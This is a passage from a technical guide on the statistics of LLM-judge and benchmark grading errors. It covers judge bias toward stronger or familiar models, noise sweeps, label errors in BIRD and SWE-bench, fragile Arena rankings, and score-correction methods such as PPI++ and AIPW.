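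Judges may favour models from their own family partly because they prefer familiar wording. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) records how probable each answer's text is under the judge model, to see how much of the family effect this explains. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) removed writing style by having ten models rate sets of story constraints that models had picked from a shared list. Self-preference disappeared when the judges did not know which model had made a selection. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another model's lowered it, whether or not the label was true. Hiding the source is therefore an easy precaution, although it does not address bias from style, length or habits.

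### Stronger models make errors that are harder to catch

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models grade one another's answers without an answer key. On maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B's FPR, the share of wrong answers it accepted, was 32% for Llama-3.1-8B and 83% for Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-32B belongs to the grader's own family, but nearly all graders accepted more wrong answers from stronger models, in all three subject areas. Weak models often contradicted themselves, which made their errors easier to catch, while strong models made a mistake early and then reasoned consistently from it.

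Graders were also slightly better at recognising correct answers from strong models. Both effects favour the generally more capable model. They widen its lead if it is also better on the test being graded, but they can reverse the ranking if a generally weaker model is better on that test, perhaps because its developers trained it for that kind of task.

Li found the same tendency in code. Three judges read patches from 35 coding agents for 250 issues in SWE-bench Verified, with each project's tests as the reference. GPT-6 Sol's false positive rate was 2% on one agent's patches and 69% on another's. On the same issues, the judges accepted failed patches from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the weaker half. Eight configurations of OpenHands, another coding agent, showed the same trend.

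The tests also make errors. If they wrongly rejected more patches from strong agents than from weak ones, the judges would appear more lenient towards strong agents even if they weren't. To check this, Li had another model, GPT-5.5, re-examine a sample. Among patches that failed the tests but that most judges accepted, it disputed 23% of the failures, and did so no more often for strong agents than for weak ones. No human has yet reviewed the patches, so the tests could still be wrongly rejecting more patches from strong agents.

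Such large differences in FPR changed the order of the agents surprisingly little. The judges' rankings had a tau of 0.71 to 0.79 with the test-based ranking. Of 60 comparisons between an old and a new version, 11 (18%) had the wrong sign. The share was higher, about 21%, in simulations where a judge's errors on each issue did not depend on the agent. Most of these versions were so close that any noisy grader would often misorder them. Because the judges favoured stronger agents, their bias often pointed in the same direction as the true gap.

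The more common problem, which occurred in eight of the 60 comparisons, was that a judge's scores showed a significant improvement but the tests did not. For one update to an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the tests showed a change of −0.4 points, while two judges' scores showed significant gains of 8.0 and 9.6.

### Testing for a difference

A grader can be accurate overall and still make more errors on one model's responses than on another's. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) shows the same problem when comparing prompts rather than models. Six models answered questions about films, cities and scientists that do not exist, and an automatic grader flagged unsupported claims. Across 288 responses the grader had an F1 of 0.916, but its false positive rate, the share of responses without unsupported claims that it wrongly flagged, ranged from 2.6% to 33.3%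 depending on the prompt. By the grader's count, telling a model that the user was confident in the model's knowledge raised the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 points over a neutral follow-up. By the reference labels for the same responses, the increase was 2.3 points, with an interval that included zero. Those labels came from another language model, so they may be wrong too.

Li points out that a labelled set of older models' outputs can show that the judge has changed, but not that it treats a new model's outputs differently. To check for that, the evaluator needs labelled outputs from each model being compared, preferably on the same randomly chosen questions.

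From these labels the evaluator can estimate sensitivity, FPR and J for each model, with an interval on each difference between models. With Crayton's approach, the evaluator can also measure the grader's effect on the gap more directly, by scoring each labelled output +1 if it is a false positive, −1 if it is a false negative and 0 if the verdict is right, then averaging the scores for each model. The difference between the two averages is the number of points by which the grader moves the gap.

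The number of labels needed depends on how large a difference the evaluator wants to detect. With about 30 correct answers from each model, an evaluator would detect biology's gap in sensitivity, 0.746 against 0.988, 80% of the time. For the FPR, Crayton calculates that about 20 truly negative outputs per group are enough to detect a difference as large as 2.6% against 33.3%. Detecting a 10-point difference, such as 20% against 30%, takes 292 per group. If only a fifth of each model's answers are wrong, that means labelling about 1,460 answers per model.

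An interval that contains zero means the data are compatible with equal errors, but they may also be compatible with very unequal ones. Crayton's FPRs of 2.6% and 33.3% came from groups of 48 responses, and a test across all six prompts did not reject equal rates (p = 0.11). In Fiedler's maths case, about 430 labelled answers per model were still compatible with a difference in J of 0.25.

To show that the errors are equal enough, the evaluator should decide how large a difference would change the conclusion, then check that the whole interval stays below it. For A and B the limit is 5 points, the size of the true lead. If the grader is just at the reversal point, it scores A 6 points too low and B 1 point too low. Detecting this 5-point difference 80% of the time takes about 490 labels per model. If the grader instead has 10% errors of both kinds for both models, it still narrows the gap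 by 1 point, because J is 0.8. Having an 80% chance of showing that this change is less than 5 points takes about 950 labels per model. Both figures assume that the grader errs independently on the two models' answers.

With that many labels, the evaluator hardly needs the grader. If exactly one of the two models is right on 17.5% of the questions, as assumed earlier, labelling both models' answers to the same 540 or so questions gives an 80% chance of detecting A's lead directly. A small audit of each model is still worth doing because it catches large differences like the one in biology. But when two models are this close, it is better to use the labels to compare them directly than to prove that the grader is fair.

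## Adding errors on purpose to see when a ranking breaks

The tolerance formula covers two models and fixed error rates. A noise sweep can handle a whole leaderboard and any pattern of errors, and it needs only the verdicts from a finished evaluation. Below, "positive" means "correct".

### The steps of a sweep

The starting point is a table of verdicts with a row for each question and a column for each model.

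1. Choose an error model. Flipping every verdict with the same probability imitates a careless rater. If the FPR and FNR differ, flip "incorrect" verdicts at the first rate and "correct" ones at the second. To imitate a wrong answer key, change the key for some questions and regrade every model's answers to them.
2. At each error rate (say 0%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 30%), draw 1,000 new sets of questions from the test at random, with repetition, using the same questions for all models. Rank the models on each set before and after flipping.
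3. For each draw, record Kendall's tau with the original ranking, the leader, and the order of every pair of models.
4. For each pair, subtract the share of draws in which it was reversed before flipping from the share after. The choice of questions causes the first kind of reversal, so only the difference is due to the grader.
5. Mark the grader's measured error rate on the curve. The margin is the distance from there to the rate at which the conclusion fails.

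For the earlier pair of models, with true scores of 0.80 and 0.75 on 500 shared questions, the tolerable grader error rate was 16% at a 10% risk. A grader with a measured error rate of 10% is 6 points below that limit, but the measured rate is uncertain. If it comes from 12 errors in 120 labels, its interval extends to 16.7%, so the true rate could be above the limit.

The original verdicts already contain errors, so flipping 10% of them when 10% are wrong leaves 18% wrong. If the errors are random, the sweep somewhat understates how much noise the ranking can tolerate, because the original errors have already narrowed the gaps between models. A sweep also compares each result with the observed order, so it shows how easily more errors would change that order, but not whether the grader has already put two models the wrong way round. Starting from reference labels is better when enough outputs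 have them.

### Why average tau is a poor alarm

Suppose ten models answer the same 500 questions. The first gets 400 right, the second 395 and the third 370, and each later model gets 25 fewer than the one before. If the questions stay fixed and each verdict flips independently, the results are:

| Verdicts flipped | Average tau | First and second reversed | Second and third reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
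| 2% | 0.99 | 14% | under 0.1% |
| 5% | 0.99 | 26% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 0.98 | 34% | 2% |
| 20% | 0.93 | 41% | 12% |
| 30% | 0.85 | 45% | 25% |

If we accept a 10% risk of error, we can no longer claim that the first model beats the second once about 1.5% of verdicts are wrong. The ranking as a whole tolerates more noise. Its average Kendall's tau with the original ranking stays above 0.9, the minimum suggested for replacing TREC's assessors, until about 25% of verdicts are wrong.

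Average tau is 1 minus twice the average share of reversed pairs. Putting the top two models in random order affects only one of the 45 pairs, so it lowers average tau by 2 × 0.5/45, or about 0.02. As the error rate rises, different pairs become unreliable at different rates, so the average declines smoothly even though some individual comparisons fail early. An evaluator who cares about the winner should plot how often the winner changes.

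The same example shows why step 4 matters. If exactly one of the top two models is right on 17.5% of questions, drawing new questions reverses their order 30% of the time even with no added errors. Adding 10% errors raises this to 37%, so the grader is responsible for only 7 percentage points of the total.

### A benchmark that kept its order

The revised version of *BigO(Bench)* (Chambon, Roziere and colleagues, 2025) includes a sweep of this kind. The benchmark tests whether models understand how a program's running time and memory use grow with input size. In the prediction task, a model names the growth class of a given program, such as O(n) for growth in proportion to input size. In the generation task, it writes a program that belongs to a requested class. The grader runs each program on increasingly large inputs and fits a curve to the measurements. It agreed with human labels on 84%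 of programs for time and 82% for memory, which raises the question of whether a grader with this error rate can rank models.

For prediction, Chambon and colleagues changed the answer key, so all models shared each error. For generation, they flipped verdicts separately for each model's programs. Errors came in three forms: random (any other class), pessimistic (one class slower or larger) and optimistic (one class faster or smaller). They used 1,000 repetitions and compared runs with and without errors on the same resampled problems. The table shows how many pairs of models changed order:

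| Task | Target error rate | Random | Pessimistic | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation, time | 3% | 1 of 66 | 2 of 66 | 1 of 66 |
| Generation, memory | 3% | 0 of 66 | 2 of 66 | 1 of 66 |
| Prediction, time | 15% | 0 of 45 | 0 of 45 | 2 of 45 |
| Prediction, memory | 15% | 0 of 66 | 3 of 66 | 9 of 66 |

The actual pessimistic and optimistic rates fell below their targets because the slowest and fastest classes each have only one neighbour. Raising the target for generation to 15% still reversed at most 3 of the 66 pairs.

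The order held because every model's score fell by nearly the same proportion. With random errors in 15.1% of the time labels, models lost between 13.7% and 14.3% of their scores. A changed label makes a right prediction count as wrong, but because the time test has 11 classes, it seldom makes a wrong prediction count as right. The FPR is therefore close to zero, and each score is multiplied by roughly the same number. In 11 of the 12 combinations in the table, the largest and smallest proportional losses differed by at most 2.3 percentage points, so only models that were almost tied could swap places.

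The gap between two models also varied less when both were graded with the same errors. With random errors in the time labels, the gap's standard deviation was 0.57 points when the models shared the errors and 1.52 points when Chambon and colleagues drew them separately for each model. Across all the forms of error, treating shared errors as independent overstated the gap's uncertainty by a factor of 1.8 to 3.0.

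The exception was memory prediction with optimistic errors, where nine reversals would lower tau to 0.73. Many memory labels are O(n), and the optimistic change turns these into O(1), or constant memory. Because O(1) is also a common wrong answer, models that tended to guess too low benefited from the faulty key. For Llama 4 Scout, 59.7% of mistakes were one class too low, and its score rose by 5.0%. For Qwen3 32B, the share was 40.9%, and its score fell by 6.7%. All models were graded with the same wrong key, but their false positive rates differed because they tended to make different mistakes.

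The generation result is less reassuring than it looks in the table. The 3% is a flip rate from running the grader three times on one model's programs, so it leaves out errors that recur on every run. Those errors can affect models unequally, because each model writes its own code and a grader that consistently misreads one way of writing a loop will penalise the models that write loops that way. Chambon and colleagues argue that recurring errors affect all models alike because the same program grades them all, but their sweep flipped verdicts without regard to coding style, so it could not detect this kind of bias.

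A ranking can also stay the same when errors distort the measurements behind it. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 44 open models on whether an action, such as running a humidifier in a dry room, is warranted. A rule computes the correct answers from annotations of what each tool does. Dong and colleagues altered the annotations until a quarter of the answers changed. The models kept their ranking on both of the paper's measures, the ability to recognise a warranted action and the readiness to act. However, the altered answers made the models appear readier to act, a shift that tau alone would not show.

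### A benchmark that cannot separate its leaders

BIRD is a benchmark in which systems translate questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. The grader runs the system's query and a reference query and compares the results, so a wrong reference query can make the grader reject a correct answer or accept a wrong one. For example, one question asks for the accounts of all clients who meet a condition, but the reference query returns only the first account.

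In *SALUS*, Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026) checked 200 random questions from BIRD's development set by hand and found errors in 68. BIRD's team released a corrected version in November 2025, but it still contained 47 of the 68 errors. To audit all 1,534 questions, Zhou and colleagues had four language models write their own queries and combined several signs of disagreement with the reference. After allowing for the auditing system's mistakes, they estimate that 37% of the labels in the corrected version are wrong (interval 30% to 43%).

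They then calculated how large a lead has to be to survive the corrections. Fixing one label changes the gap between two systems by at most two questions, when one system gains a point and the other loses one. Zhou and colleagues assumed that all 564 labels they counted as wrong would do this, each in a random direction:

standard deviation of the gap = 2 × √564 / 1,534 = 3.1 points

For 95% confidence, a lead would have to exceed 1.645 times this, or 5.09 points. The first-placed system does not lead any of the next 20 by that much.

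This threshold is an upper bound, and probably a loose one. When two systems return the same result for a question, a correction changes both scores equally and the gap between them stays the same. If a correction moved the gap by two questions in 5% of cases, by one question in 20% and not at all in the rest, the threshold would be 1.6 points. Zhou and colleagues accept that similar systems respond alike to corrections and that the true threshold may be lower. The bound would be too low, however, if the corrections favoured one system on average, because it assumes they favour neither. For example, a system tuned to the annotators' mistakes would lose points with every correction.

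BIRD's top systems are 1 to 3 points apart, so even the lower threshold leaves some of their order unsettled. Even with perfect labels, sampling 1,534 questions would make leads below about 1.8 points uncertain if exactly one of the two systems being compared is right on 17.5% of them. The audit therefore justifies caution about the top of the list, but a pair that is "not significantly different" may be in the wrong order, or in the right order with too little evidence to prove it.

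BIRD also has a hidden test set, whose labels outsiders cannot audit. For the top 30 systems, the rankings on the development and test sets had a tau of 0.664, while Zhou and colleagues' noise model predicted 0.41. They suggest that both sets contain the same kinds of labelling error, so a system that benefits from the errors in one also benefits in the other. If the test set were clean, they argue, two systems too close to separate on the development set should keep the same order on the test set only about half the time.

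However, the way they computed the predicted tau made it almost bound to come out lower than the observed one. The calculation uses the same pairs, but shrinks each pair's +1 (agreement) or −1 (disagreement) towards zero, and shrinks it more when the gap is small compared with the assumed noise. With a standard deviation of 3.1 points, a pair 1 point apart that keeps its order in both rankings counts as 0.25 instead of 1. Since 3.1 is an upper limit on the noise, the values shrink too much. Zhou and colleagues mention an overestimated noise level as one alternative explanation, along with differences between the two sets. Shared labelling errors remain plausible, but an observed tau of 0.664 against a predicted 0.41 is weak evidence for them. Only an audit of the hidden labels would settle the matter.

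The results on BIRD and BigO(Bench) look opposite partly because the calculations differ. Chambon and colleagues measured what typical errors did to actual predictions, while Zhou and colleagues calculated the most damage that wrong labels could do if they were evenly balanced between systems.

### Removing the votes that matter most

A stricter test removes the few verdicts on which a lead depends. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, applied it to sites such as Chatbot Arena, where users see two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. These sites usually rank models with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a strength θ and sets

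probability that model i beats model j = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

Trying every possible set of votes would take far too long. Huang and colleagues instead estimate how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models, remove the votes that contribute most, and fit the strengths again to confirm that the order has changed. The method can miss a fragile ranking, but every reversal it reports is real. The number of votes needed to replace the top model was:

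| Source | Voters | Votes removed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | people | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | people | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Search Arena | people | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| MT-bench | people | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

In the two Chatbot Arena votes, a GPT-4 version lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. That version was competing with another GPT-4 version for first place. Upsets like these have an unusually large effect because the Bradley–Terry model assigns them a very low probability, so fitting them lowers the loser's estimated strength.

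Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench's ranking is sturdier because experts voted on carefully designed questions. It also includes only six models, and rankings are harder to overturn when the scores are further apart. Rankings based on human votes and on language model votes were about equally fragile.

Removing the votes that matter most to a ranking measures how narrow a lead is, but not how likely the lead is to be wrong. If only one particular pair of votes would change the leader, removing two votes at random would pick that pair about once in 1.7 billion tries. For the two models with 400 and 375 correct answers out of 500, changing 26 carefully chosen verdicts out of 1,000, or 2.6%, reverses the order. The tolerance for random errors is 16%.

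The worst case matters most when someone is trying to cause it. Huang and colleagues cite Min and colleagues (2025), who showed that a few hundred planted votes among 1.7 million could significantly change the top of Chatbot Arena. A careless vote does less damage than a planted one. Zhao and colleagues (2025), also cited by Huang and colleagues, found that replacing 10% of the votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places.

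### Repairing the grader and ranking again

The most direct test is to correct the grader's errors and see whether the ranking changes. In an early example that Chambon and colleagues recount, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) estimated that on average at least 3.3% of the labels in ten widely used test sets were wrong. Correcting them left the rankings on the full ImageNet and CIFAR-10 image sets unchanged. The order began to change only when the mislabelled images, scored with corrected labels, made up a larger share of the test. With an increase of 6 percentage points, the small network ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50. The larger network had learned more of the labelling mistakes in its training data, and the original test labels contained the same kinds of mistake, which had raised its score.

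Repairs to code benchmarks have changed more ranking positions. *UTBoost* used GPT-4o to write extra tests for SWE-bench tasks, and two of its authors reviewed every case where a submitted patch and the official solution behaved differently. The original tests were too weak in 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The program that reads the test logs also misread results spread over several lines. Repairing both faults exposed 169 patches in Verified that had wrongly passed and changed 11 of 45 positions. In SWE-bench Lite, which has 300 tasks, it exposed 176 such patches and changed 18 of 44 positions.

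The stronger tests by Yu and colleagues rejected far more passing patches, 2,184 of 11,041 (19.8%). The Spearman correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.82, compared with 0.98 for *UTBoost*'s repair. Four of the top five agents changed rank significantly.

A sweep shows how much of this reordering random errors could explain. The old leader had 394 passing patches and the runner-up had 387. If the new tests had rejected 19.8% of each agent's patches at random, the two would have swapped places 31% of the time. The new tests actually rejected 83 of the leader's patches and 60 of the runner-up's. Random rejection would make the leader lose at least 23 more patches than the runner-up only about 3% of the time. This suggests that the old tests favoured the leader, although this pair is not a fair sample because it stands out for having swapped.

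A change in rank means little if the original order was unreliable. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) examined a later SWE-bench Verified leaderboard on which the two leading agents each solved 396 of the 500 tasks and six more were within 14 tasks of them. It found no statistically significant difference in any of the 29 pairs compared, even without allowing for faulty tasks. The paper cites an audit that found problems in more than a quarter of the tasks, and removing those tasks changed the ranking. With agents this close, removing a quarter of the tasks at random would probably change it too, so an evaluator should test random removal before attributing the change to the faulty tasks.

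Zhou and colleagues report that Jin and colleagues (2026) made similar corrections to the labels in two text-to-SQL benchmarks, Spider 2.0-Snow and a smaller version of BIRD, and that systems moved by up to nine places in the rankings.

### Sweeping errors that favour one model

A sweep with random flips measures tolerance only to random errors. A ranking can withstand many random flips even though a small bias towards one model would overturn it. The table shows the chance of ranking model A (400 correct answers) and model B (375) in the wrong order when the questions vary as well. In the second column, every verdict can flip. In the third, the grader errs only by rejecting some of A's correct answers.

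| Error rate | Random errors on both models | False negatives on A only |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 2% | 0.8% | 4% |
| 4% | 1.4% | 18% |
| 6% | 2.4% | 46% |
| 8% | 3.5% | 75% |
| 10% | 5% | 92% |

When errors fall only on A's correct answers, the tolerance at a 10% risk drops from 16% to about 3%, even though these errors produce fewer than half as many wrong verdicts at each rate. In Fiedler's biology comparison, the judge's sensitivity differed by 24 points between the two models.

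For a full leaderboard, the evaluator can repeat this for each model that matters to the conclusion, raising the FNR for the leader or the FPR for a challenger. Tying the errors to a property of the outputs is more realistic, and the evaluator then doesn't have to choose which model they hurt. If the calibration set shows that the grader rejects long answers or answers in decimals, the evaluator should flip the verdicts on those answers at rising rates and leave the others alone.

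The pattern of errors can also matter more than their rate in training data. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (Khan and Misri, 2026) trained a small classifier on labels with added errors. A second labeller disagreed with 3.5% of the paper's test labels. On the paper's curves, that rate corresponds to a loss of 0.1 points of accuracy if the errors are random, and 1.3 points if each error replaces an answer with the one most easily confused with it. Each noisy setting had only one training run, so the exact ratio between these losses is uncertain. About half of the disagreements over which option was right named the easily confused answer, so the random curve alone would probably have understated the loss of accuracy.

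## Correcting the scores and reporting only the ranks the data support

Labels on a sample of each model's outputs can be used to check whether the grader favours one model and to correct the scores. The corrections below start with the one that assumes most about the grader's errors and end with one that assumes almost nothing. "Positive" means "correct" throughout.

### Inverting the observed score

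Since the observed score is FPR + J × T, an evaluator who knows the error rates can solve for the true score T. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for disease screening:

corrected score = (observed score − FPR) / J

An observed score of 0.74 from a grader with 10% errors of each kind becomes (0.74 − 0.10)/0.8, or 0.80. Estimated error rates bring their own uncertainty. For n graded outputs, and a separate calibration set with m₁ correct and m₀ incorrect outputs, Lee and colleagues start from

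standard error = √[ observed × (1 − observed)/n + (1 − T)² × FPR × (1 − FPR)/m₀ + T² × FNR × (1 − FNR)/m₁ ] / J

and add small adjustments for short tests. With 1,000 graded outputs and 200 labelled ones (160 correct, 40 incorrect), the standard error is 3.2 points and the 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 0.86. An interval that ignored the grader's errors would run from 0.71 to 0.77 and miss the true score.

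For a strong model, most of the uncertainty comes from the FNR, because T² is large. Labelling 100 correct and 100 incorrect outputs would widen the margin from 6.2 to 6.9 points. Lee and colleagues suggest first labelling about ten outputs of each kind, then using the resulting error rates to decide how to divide the rest.

The whole expression is divided by J, so the interval widens quickly as the grader gets worse. The margin is 10.4 points at a 20% error rate and 37 points at 40%. If those 200 labels came from the model's own outputs, averaging them would give a margin of 5.5 points without a grader. Under Lee and colleagues' condition, a grader with equal FPR and FNR needs a J of at least 0.71 for the correction to beat that average, even with unlimited graded outputs. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes met the condition, although GPT-4.1-mini did on AlpacaEval.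 The correction is therefore most attractive when one set of labels can be used for many models.

### What happens when the error rates come from another model

Reusing labels in this way is safe if the grader has the same FPR and FNR on every model, even if the models' true scores differ. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* gives the exact error when it does not. Write s and f for the grader's sensitivity and FPR on the new model's outputs, and s₀, f₀ and J₀ for the values from the calibration set. With plenty of data, the corrected score is off by

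bias = [ T × (s − s₀) + (1 − T) × (f − f₀) ] / J₀

The numerator is how much the grader favours the new model, calculated as before but relative to the calibration outputs, and dividing by J₀ enlarges it. In the earlier example, A and B have true scores of 0.80 and 0.75 and the same FPR, but sensitivity is 0.90 for A and 0.97 for B. Correcting B's score with A's error rates gives a bias of 0.75 × 0.07/0.8, or 6.6 points, so B's corrected score is 0.816 and B appears better than A.

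Applying the same correction to every model's score cannot fix a wrong ranking, because subtracting the same number from every score and dividing by the same positive number leaves the models in their original order.

### Using labels from each model

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) avoids the problem by correcting each model's score with labels on that model's own outputs. It starts with the grader's average on the unlabelled outputs and adds the average difference between label and verdict on the labelled ones. Suppose the grader marks 74% of 1,000 unlabelled outputs correct. In a further random sample of 200 labelled outputs, 77% are correct according to the grader and 82% according to the labels. The corrected score is 74% + (82% − 77%) = 79%.

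With a poor grader, this can be less precise than ignoring the grader. PPI++ therefore adds a weight, λ:

corrected score = average label + λ × (grader's average on unlabelled outputs − grader's average on labelled outputs)

The share of answers the grader marked correct was 3 points higher in the labelled sample than in the rest, which suggests that the sample was slightly too favourable. PPI++ lowers the average label by a fraction λ of that difference. Setting λ to 0 uses the labels alone, and setting it to 1 gives plain PPI.

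The best λ depends on how well the grader's verdicts predict whether answers are correct. In the table of 1,000 answers near the start, 97% of the answers marked correct and 31% of those marked incorrect were actually correct. The difference, 0.67, is the best λ when unlabelled outputs are unlimited. With 1,000 unlabelled and 200 labelled outputs, the best λ falls to 0.55, and the estimate is 0.82 − 0.55 × 0.03, or 0.80. In practice, evaluators estimate λ from the labelled sample.

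The table compares the 95% margins, in points, for a model with a true score of 0.80, 1,000 unlabelled outputs and 200 labelled ones:

| Grader errors | Rogan–Gladen | PPI | PPI++ | Labels alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.2 | 5.1 | 4.1 | 5.5 |
| 20% | 10.4 | 6.6 | 4.9 | 5.5 |
| 30% | 17.6 | 7.8 | 5.3 | 5.5 |
| 40% | 37.3 | 8.7 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

Rogan–Gladen does worst because it uses the labels only to estimate the grader's error rates, not to measure the model directly. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, given large samples, PPI is more precise than Rogan–Gladen for any imperfect grader that is better than chance. It also derives an estimator from the *efficient influence function*, which gives the lowest variance the data allow. This estimator replaces each verdict with the average label among outputs that received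 that verdict, then corrects the result with the labelled sample. For yes-or-no verdicts, it is equivalent to PPI++ in large samples. For ratings, it can be more precise because it can learn a separate average for each rating instead of assuming that quality rises linearly with the rating.

Chen and colleagues tried the methods on human votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, using 10% of the 414 to 494 votes in each comparison as labels. The 90% intervals for Claude's win rate were 0.76 to 0.96 wide with Rogan–Gladen and 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++. The 41 to 49 labels alone would have given narrower intervals, about 0.23 to 0.26 wide. The judges had a J between 0.14 and 0.46, so their verdicts added little to the PPI++ estimate, though the method did protect it from their errors.

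PPI++ needs labels for a random sample of the outputs it is correcting. If the labels instead come from an easier or harder set on which half the answers are correct, and the grader makes 10% errors of each kind, its errors cancel on that set. Plain PPI then makes no adjustment and leaves the score at 0.74. Labels from another model cause the same problem. Fiedler shows that the only λ that removes this bias is 1/J, which reduces PPI++ to Rogan–Gladen.

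Even with labels from both models, luck can distort a comparison. In the earlier biology comparison, PPI++ with Mistral Large as the judge ranked the two models correctly but estimated the gap at 14.9 points instead of 4.8, and its interval (5.9 to 23.7) excluded the true gap. Because J was so low, PPI++ relied mostly on the labelled questions, which probably happened to favour the better model.

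### A random audit with known chances

Dividing by each output's chance of selection, as in the earlier check of rejected answers, also lets an evaluator label long or doubtful outputs more often than easy ones. *Augmented inverse-probability weighting* (AIPW) combines this with a prediction for each output, usually based on the grader's verdict and on features such as length. Every output needs a known, non-zero chance of selection. An output without a label contributes its prediction. A labelled output contributes

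prediction + (label − prediction) / chance of being labelled

and the corrected score is the average of all contributions. Suppose ten similar outputs are all wrong, but the prediction for each is 0.9, and the evaluator labels one of the ten at random. The nine unlabelled outputs contribute 0.9 each, or 8.1 in total. The labelled one contributes 0.9 + (0 − 0.9)/0.1, which is −8.1. The average is 0, the true score.

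Random sampling makes the estimate unbiased no matter how wrong the predictions are, though poor predictions widen the interval. For this to hold, the evaluator must draw the audited outputs at random, make each prediction without using that output's own label, and have correct labels.

*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* compares audits with a reused correction on four agents, in 250 simulated runs. The judge's errors depend on what an agent did, and the agents behave differently. The reused correction had exact average error rates from the calibration set, so sampling error in those rates played no part:

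| Method | Average error | Largest bias | 95% intervals containing the true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reused Rogan–Gladen correction | 16.8 points | 24.5 points | 1.6% |
| Audit with equal chances | 2.3 points | under 0.3 points | 93.9% |
| Audit favouring uncertain outputs | 2.1 points | under 0.3 points | 95.0% |

The reused correction recovered the full ranking in none of the 250 runs, while both audits usually recovered it. The benchmark is semi-synthetic, and according to the paper, tests with real agents and live judges are still needed. Once the built-in biases are large enough to reverse an expected order, nearly every run will reverse it, so the result is weak evidence of how often such reversals happen in practice.

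Estimating separate error rates for each kind of output is a compromise between the two methods, but it needs many labels. The paper divides runs into 48 groups by length, type of task and number of tool calls, and requires at least five labels of each class in a group. With 600 calibration labels, the groups that qualified covered 21% of the runs being scored, and the average error was 18.8 points. With 4,800 labels, they covered 80%, and the average error was 7.7 points. Auditing a random 12% of the runs kept the average error at or below 2 points. The paper doesn't say how many runs there were, so readers cannot compare the total number of labels the two approaches used.

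If nobody has labelled some kinds of output, the data may support only a range for the score. In one example, the calibration data cover only an agent's short runs, which are 80% of the total, and successes among these contribute 0.445 to its score. The long runs could all be failures or all be successes, so the score is between 0.445 and 0.645. The true score, 0.525, is within this range, but assuming that the judge's error rates on short runs also hold for long ones gives 0.431, which is below it.

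Favouring uncertain outputs when sampling reduces the variance little. In a larger simulation, giving every output an equal chance of selection produced a variance only 7.7% above that of the ideal allocation. Most evaluators can therefore use a simple random sample, which is also easier to explain.

### How many labels a grader can save

None of these methods makes human labels unnecessary. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove a limit on the savings. Let ρ be the correlation between verdicts and labels on a model's outputs. With unlimited free verdicts, the best unbiased estimator reaches a given precision with a share ρ² fewer labels. For a grader with 10% errors of each kind:

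| Model's true score | ρ² | Labels needed instead of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.64 | 360 |
| 0.80 | 0.53 | 470 |
| 0.90 | 0.39 | 610 |
| 0.95 | 0.25 | 750 |

The same grader saves fewer labels as the model gets better. Dorner and colleagues prove that if the grader's agreement with the labels is at least 50% and no higher than the model's true score, ρ² is at most 0.5, so the grader can at most halve the number of labels needed. The grader in the table agrees with 90% of labels, so this limit applies to the models scoring 0.90 and 0.95. When judging an answer is about as hard as producing one, this condition roughly means that the grader is no better than the model it grades.

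The proof covers yes-or-no verdicts, labels drawn uniformly at random, and estimators that are unbiased whatever the grader's error pattern. For a grader that gives probabilities, Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit for PPI++ only. If the grader makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from a factor of two to a factor of four. The savings can be large on tasks where checking a solution is much easier than finding one. An evaluator can also save more labels by assuming that error rates carry over between models, but this assumption brings back the transport bias.

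On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, the possible saving stayed below half except when strong judges graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts increased the saving, which then slightly exceeded half when Llama 3.1 405B graded Llama 3 70B. These models date from 2023 and 2024. Newer judges are more accurate, but so are the models they grade, and the limit depends on how accurate the judge is relative to the model it grades.

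High agreement does not guarantee that a grader saves labels. Suppose a model has a true score of 0.95 and a grader ignores the answers, marking a random 95% of them correct. The grader agrees with 90.5% of the labels and its average score is exactly right, but it saves no labels because ρ is zero.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends using a judge when ρ² is at least 0.4 and describes it as too poor to use below 0.2. Arawjo's software reports a correction only when it has at least 15 labels, but 15 is far too few to settle a close comparison.

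### Building rank sets

Corrected scores still have margins of several points, so listing them in order claims more than the data show. A *rank set* lists every position that a model could hold. For K models,

best possible rank = 1 + number of models shown to be better

worst possible rank = K − number of models shown to be worse

"Shown" means that a statistical test supports the direction. Testing both directions for every pair of four models takes 12 tests. Running each test at the usual 5% level would produce too many false findings, so evaluators often use Holm's correction. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/12, the next with 0.05/11 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

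Suppose the four models from the earlier example score 0.80, 0.75, 0.73 and 0.60 on 500 shared questions with reference labels. Exactly one model is right on 17.5% of questions for each pair among A, B and C, and on 25% for pairs that include D. The six tests in the direction of the observed lead give:

| Pair | Gap | p-value | Holm threshold | Order shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C against D | 13 to 20 points | under 0.0001 | 0.0042 to 0.0050 | yes |
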